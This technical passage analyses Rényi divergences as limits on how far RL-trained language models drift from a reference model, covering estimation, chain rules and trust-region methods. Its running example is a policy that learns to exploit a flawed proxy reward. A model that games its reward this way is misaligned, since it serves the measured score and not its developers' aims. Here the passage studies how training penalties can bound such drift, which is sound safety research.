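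When choosing among sampled responses, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) sets the order for each prompt according to how heavy the tail of the proxy reward is. It uses the power divergence T_α (also called the Tsallis divergence), with orders ranging from KL to chi-squared. Varying the order is sensible because a single order would be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others. But the tail estimate can only reflect the scores observed. If one response in a thousand exploits the proxy, a sample of a hundred will miss the exploit about 90 percent of the time, and its scores may then look light-tailed.

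*IRIS* (2026) changes the order during training instead. It fine-tunes a language model by comparing the model's own responses with those in a dataset, and sets

$$\alpha_t = 1 + c\,\hat D_t,$$

where D̂_t is the gap in average reward between the two sets of responses and c is a positive constant. The order falls towards one as the model catches up with the data. Here the divergence measures how far the model still is from a target, so the schedule may help the model learn but doesn't say how to limit its departure from a trusted reference.

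A further experiment suggests that average performance is a poor guide to choosing the order. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) applies a penalty based on Rényi entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals a constant minus its Rényi divergence from the uniform distribution. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, orders 0.5, 1 and 2 gave indistinguishable accuracy over three runs. Order 0.1 never clearly improved on training without the penalty, and at order 0.25 accuracy collapsed when the penalty was strong. Three runs can't detect small differences, and the experiment didn't involve a trusted reference. Still, the calculations above support the same conclusion, because bounds from different orders can differ by a factor of thousands on a one-in-a-million event and be nearly equal on events common enough to affect a benchmark score.

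A developer can at least work backwards from a target. Suppose the policy must not produce an event more often than p, and the limit is B nats. Rearranging Hölder's event bound gives the order that guarantees this:

$$\alpha \ge \left(1-\frac{\ln(1/p)}{L-B}\right)^{-1},$$

as long as p is above e^B·Q(E). If it isn't, Hölder's bound can't guarantee the target at any order. In the normal example, a limit of 2.85 nats permits a gain of 2 standard deviations at every order. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand then takes an order of about 2.7, and keeping it below one in ten thousand takes about 6.2. The calculation needs an estimate of Q(E), and if the event is really ten times more common than the developer thinks, the order 6.2 limit guarantees only about 7 in ten thousand.

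## Measuring and enforcing the divergence on real models

Choosing an order only helps if a developer can measure the divergence of that order on an actual model. With language models the density ratio is easy to compute, because the model gives a probability for every token. For a response x with tokens x₁ to x_T, write x_{<t} for the prompt and the tokens before position t. Then

$$\ln w(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

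KL averages this sum under P, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL. Each term on the right compares two next-token distributions, and a program can calculate it exactly by summing over the vocabulary. Only the prefixes x_{<t} have to be sampled.

### Why the other orders do not split

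The other orders average a power of w, which is a product over tokens, and such an average only splits when the factors are independent. For a first token X and the rest of the response Y, the exact relation is

$$D_\alpha(P_{XY}\|Q_{XY}) = D_\alpha(P_X\|Q_X) + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{X\sim R}\Big[e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(P_{Y|X}\|Q_{Y|X})}\Big],$$

where R(x) is proportional to P(x)^α·Q(x)^(1−α). Above order one, R favours openings that have become more likely, and the exponential favours openings after which the two models disagree most.

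Suppose the exploit always begins with an unusual opening, which P uses 10 percent of the time and Q uses 1 percent of the time. After that opening, P always completes the exploit and Q completes it 10 percent of the time. After any other opening, the two models behave identically. The overall probability of the exploit is then 0.1 under P and 0.001 under Q, as before.

| | KL | Order two | Order infinity |
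|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| Rest, averaged over P's openings | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sum of these two | 0.37 | 0.83 | 2.53 |
| Whole response | 0.37 | 2.38 | 4.61 |
| First token plus worst case for the rest | 2.45 | 2.90 | 4.61 |

Adding up averages is correct for KL but badly underestimates the higher orders. The last row uses an inequality that does hold at every order:

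$$D_\alpha(P_{XY}\|Q_{XY}) \le D_\alpha(P_X\|Q_X) + \max_x D_\alpha(P_{Y|X=x}\|Q_{Y|X=x}).$$

Berta and Tomamichel (2022) start from this inequality for their quantum versions in *Chain rules for quantum channels*, and Mironov proves the same rule for a sequence of private procedures. *The aBc Problem and Equator Sampling Renyi Divergences* (2019) shows that, for orders of one and above, the divergence of the whole is also bounded below by the average divergence of the rest, taken over P's openings.

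Applying the upper bound token by token adds up the worst cases. If no token becomes more than 1.01 times as likely, a text of 1,000 tokens can still become 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. The guarantee is much stronger if, in addition, no token becomes less likely by more than the same factor. The result for repeated steps in the previous section then keeps the order-two divergence of the whole text below 0.1 nats, and a one-in-a-million event becomes at most about five times as likely. But nobody can check every possible opening of a text, so a developer would have to build such a limit into the way the policy generates tokens.

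A Rényi divergence of order below one can stay small for a whole sequence while changes at individual positions accumulate. Let Q be 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and let P follow Q 90 percent of the time and otherwise produce all heads. Under P, each toss lands heads 55 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 69 nats and grows with the number of tosses, but the divergence of order one-half is about 0.105 and stays there however long the sequence gets. Half the KL divergence bounds the combined change across positions, but Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, use this construction to prove that no fixed multiple of a divergence of order below one can.

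### Estimating the divergence from samples

Without a chain rule, the obvious method is to sample n whole responses from P, compute w for each and average:

$$\hat D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)^{\alpha-1}\right).$$

jessicata proposed this estimate as part of a training objective. At order infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio in the sample, which can never exceed the true value.

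The sample average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the estimate is too low on average for orders above one. A larger problem is that the true average may depend on responses that the sample doesn't contain. In the running example, a sample of ten responses from P has a 35 percent chance of containing no exploit. The next table gives the estimates from a sample that has missed the exploit but contains the other responses in their expected proportions.

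| Order | Estimate without the exploit | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 4.35 |
| ∞ | 1.40 | 4.61 |

The shortfall grows with the order. In the previous section's example of a normal distribution shifted by one standard deviation, D_α depends mostly on ratios near x = α, which is α − 1 standard deviations above the centre of P. Only about one sample in 30,000 falls that far out at order 5, and about one in 10¹⁹ at order 10. With 10,000 samples, the order-10 estimate is typically near 3.3, while the true divergence is 5.

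Changing the estimator does not remove this difficulty in general. *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences* (Skorski, 2017) assumes that Q is known exactly and P only through samples, as when an auditor can read a model's outputs but not its probabilities. For orders above one, the number of samples needed depends on the smallest probabilities under Q and has no general upper limit. At order two, an outcome with probability 10⁻¹² under Q and 10⁻⁶ under P can raise the divergence from about 0 to 0.69, but it appears only about once in a million samples from P. Skorski also proves that with k possible outcomes, the worst case always requires at least about √k samples, which is 10²⁵ for ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000.

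A developer with both models' probabilities can compute the exact ratio for each sampled response, but sampling can still miss rare responses with large ratios. The GRPO experiments at orders 1 to 10 estimated their divergences on 16 prompts, far too few to rule out such responses. For a specific suspected harm, measuring how often each model produces it is easier. By the data processing inequality, those two frequencies give a lower bound on the divergence at every order.

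### Variational and neural estimators

Another approach turns estimation into optimisation. For any function g of the outcome with finite averages, and any order above zero other than one,

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) \ge \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{(\alpha-1)g}\big] - \ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{\alpha g}\big],$$

with equality when g is ln w. Esposito and colleagues use this formula for orders below one. Above order one, it is a rearrangement of the exponential-utility bound described earlier. A neural estimator trains a network g to make the right-hand side as large as possible, so it needs samples from P and Q but no probabilities.

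Every g gives a valid lower bound when the averages are exact, but an estimate from samples can exceed the true divergence, because a sample from Q can miss the outcomes that make the second average large. Suppose g is exactly ln w in the running example and the sample from P has the right proportions. There is a 90 percent chance that a hundred samples from Q all miss the exploit, and the order-two estimate is then about 4.3 instead of 2.48. Capping g makes the estimate more stable but hides any ratio above the cap. Even a perfect lower bound can't certify that a policy is within its budget, since that takes an upper bound.

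There is little reason to train such a network for text, because the two models already provide ln w. Neural estimators are more useful for things whose probabilities are unknown, such as the states an agent visits or a model's internal representations.

### What a reported divergence refers to

Two teams can measure the same pair of models and get very different numbers, because several choices come before the estimate.

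*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual objective, which averages the KL divergence over prompts. At other Rényi orders, the average divergence over prompts differs from the divergence of the joint distribution of prompts and responses. In the earlier example, where 1 percent of prompts have a D₂ of 10, the average is 0.1 but the joint divergence is 5.4. A guarantee for every user must use the worst prompt's divergence, which is 10.

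*Beyond KL Divergence* (Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu, 2026) replaces KL with other divergences and sums them token by token to keep the calculation manageable. The expected sum equals the divergence between whole responses for KL, but it is generally a different penalty for other divergences. The two-token example shows how much smaller that penalty can be than the whole-response divergence.

Some programs save memory by tracking only the most likely tokens and merging the rest into one group. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that this underestimates KL by exactly the divergence inside the merged group. Suppose the tracked tokens keep the same probabilities and the merged tokens total 1 percent under both models, but one merged token rises from 0.0001 percent to 0.5 percent. The true KL divergence is 0.04, D₂ is 3.3 and D_∞ is 8.5, but the calculation with merged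 tokens gives zero at every order.

**Actions or visited states.** Many methods average the divergence over the states that the *old* policy visits, as *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) does. In the two-token example, averaging the second token's KL divergence over Q's openings gives 0.02 instead of 0.23, because Q rarely uses the opening that leads to the exploit. In the correlated-proxies experiments, comparing visited states mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared.

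An agent's developer can compute the density ratio for a complete episode. Given the same history, the environment's response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and only the ratios of the models' token probabilities remain. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between episodes is an upper bound on the divergence between visited states. The bound can be very loose for long episodes, since two policies may word their actions differently and still reach the same states.

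The probabilities depend on the software that computes them. Zhang notes that the generation and training engines can compute different probabilities even with identical parameters. Sampling settings also matter, because if Q's engine discards unlikely tokens and P's doesn't, any divergence of order one or more can be infinite.

**The reference checkpoint.** The divergence can be small at each stage of training but large in total, as the previous section showed. For any text, however, the log ratios add across stages, so measuring the total requires only the original checkpoint and a sample from the final model.

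### Penalties and trust regions in current training

Some recent methods keep a penalty for moving the policy away from a fixed reference, as in the standard RLHF objective. Others drop this penalty and limit only the size of each update. These examples come from research papers that propose new methods, so they show which practices are in use but not how common each one is in commercial training.

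Yuan and colleagues keep a fixed reference model, and one of their methods replaces the KL penalty with half the squared difference between the two models' token probabilities. On GSM8K, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 86.7 percent accuracy, compared with 81.2 percent for their baseline. However, the squared difference is not very sensitive to probability ratios. If a token's probability rises to 0.1, the penalty is about 0.005 whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

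They also write that all existing group-based methods (GRPO and its variants) use KL for regularisation, which is too sweeping. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) omits the KL penalty to the reference and describes this as consistent with earlier practice.

Methods without a fixed reference usually still have a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy from the one that generated the data. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) imposed an explicit divergence limit, which takes a lot of computation to enforce on large models. PPO and GRPO instead clip the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once an update has pushed the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the training objective. Clipping doesn't pull the ratio back into the range, so it isn't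 a hard limit.

Ratio-variance methods replace the clip with a limit on the spread of the ratios. Let w now be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage, an estimate of how much better than average the token turned out to be. The problem is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,A] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]\le\delta.$$

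The constraint limits the chi-squared divergence between next-token distributions, averaged over the old policy's states. It is therefore an order-two constraint whose reference, the old policy, changes during training. Luo and colleagues justify it as an approximation to many divergences. For a small update, an f-divergence is about f″(1)/2 times the variance of w, which gives half the variance for KL. The approximation fails for large changes. In the running example, half the variance is 5.4, while the KL divergence is 0.73.

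During training, the algorithm raises the penalty on variance when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers the penalty when the policy is below it. A token with a large ratio still contributes to learning, whereas with clipping it would not. Luo and colleagues report better average scores than strong baselines such as GRPO in six of seven language-model settings. The tasks were mathematics problems, so the results are better evidence about efficient learning than about resisting a flawed reward.

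Researchers disagree about whether ratios are the right quantity to limit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that ratios exaggerate changes to rare tokens. They compare a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. If all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the divergences are as follows.

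| Change in the token | Total variation | KL | Order two | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.54 | 3.0 |

Only order infinity ranks the first change as larger. DRPO, the method from Yao and colleagues, penalises the absolute change in probability. They have a good case for this choice for stable learning, but it is a weakness for preventing rare harms. With a permitted change of 0.2, a value they use to illustrate a related method, a token's probability can rise from one in a billion to one in five without leaving the trust region.

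### Limits on each update and limits on total departure

The problem with training in stages also arises within a single stage, because a trust region moves with the policy. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, and each of 500 updates multiplies its odds by 1.02. Every update is well inside the usual clipping range, and the KL divergences of all 500 updates sum to only about 0.0002. By the end, the exploit has a probability of 2 percent, and the policy's divergence from the original model is 0.17 in KL, 5.9 in D₂ and 9.9 in D_∞.

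The same thing happens with a KL penalty if its reference moves. Zhang's method, KLPO, penalises divergence from the policy that generated the data and needs no separate reference model. If the reward stays the same and each update reaches its optimum, T updates of this kind at the response level give

$$P_T(x) \propto Q(x)\,e^{T\hat r(x)/\beta},$$

which is the solution for a fixed reference with the penalty divided by T. In the running example, one such update produces the exploit 10 percent of the time, a second 84 percent and a third more than 99 percent. KLPO is meant to cope with data from slightly outdated checkpoints, which it can do without limiting the total. But a developer who replaces a fixed KL penalty with a moving one has removed the limit on total departure, even though the code still contains a KL term.

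A developer can use both a trust region, which makes each update reliable, and a limit on total divergence from the original checkpoint, which restricts the combined effect of many updates. A team that trains with only the trust region can still measure the total divergence periodically and stop when it grows too large. The sampling problems above apply to that measurement, so a low reading is weaker evidence of a small shift than a high reading is of a large one.

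### Token probabilities and meaning

Jiang and colleagues object to measuring departure in tokens because any divergence between token distributions is a coarse proxy for differences in behaviour. For example, "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter but mean different things.

A large Rényi divergence can come from a change in style that nobody would care about. If a model switches entirely to a greeting that the reference model used once in a thousand responses, the divergence is 6.9 nats at every order. A policy can use up its whole divergence budget on such changes.

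The divergence between two distributions doesn't depend on how similar their strings look. A model that starts writing "Hit there" has a large divergence if the reference almost never wrote it, even if the reference often wrote something spelled almost the same way. If the meaning of a response depends only on its text and the prompt, the data processing inequality guarantees that the divergence between meanings is no larger than the divergence between texts. Limiting the text divergence therefore limits changes in meaning, although it also restricts rewording that keeps the meaning the same. It doesn't distinguish harmless new meanings from dangerous ones.

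Their alternative, GANPO, compares the internal representations that the policy and the reference produce for the same prompts and responses. Because these representations have no known probabilities, GANPO uses discriminators, networks trained to distinguish the two models' representations, and penalises the policy when the discriminators can do so. The technique comes from generative adversarial networks. Jiang and colleagues describe these as notoriously unstable in training, so they use a variant that compares each representation with the average of the other group. Adding the penalty to existing preference-training methods improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark.

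GANPO has two weaknesses as a safety limit. The responses come from a fixed dataset, so the penalty doesn't directly test new kinds of response that the policy has begun to write. The method also starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is insensitive to large probability ratios. An outcome with a probability of 0.1 under P adds at most 0.035 to this divergence, even if the outcome is impossible under Q.

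A simpler way to account for meaning is to sort responses into categories, such as refusals, correct answers and exploits, and compare how often each model produces them. With few categories, a sample of ordinary size is enough to estimate the frequency of all but the rarest. As with any coarse labels, the divergence between the category distributions is only a lower bound on the full divergence.
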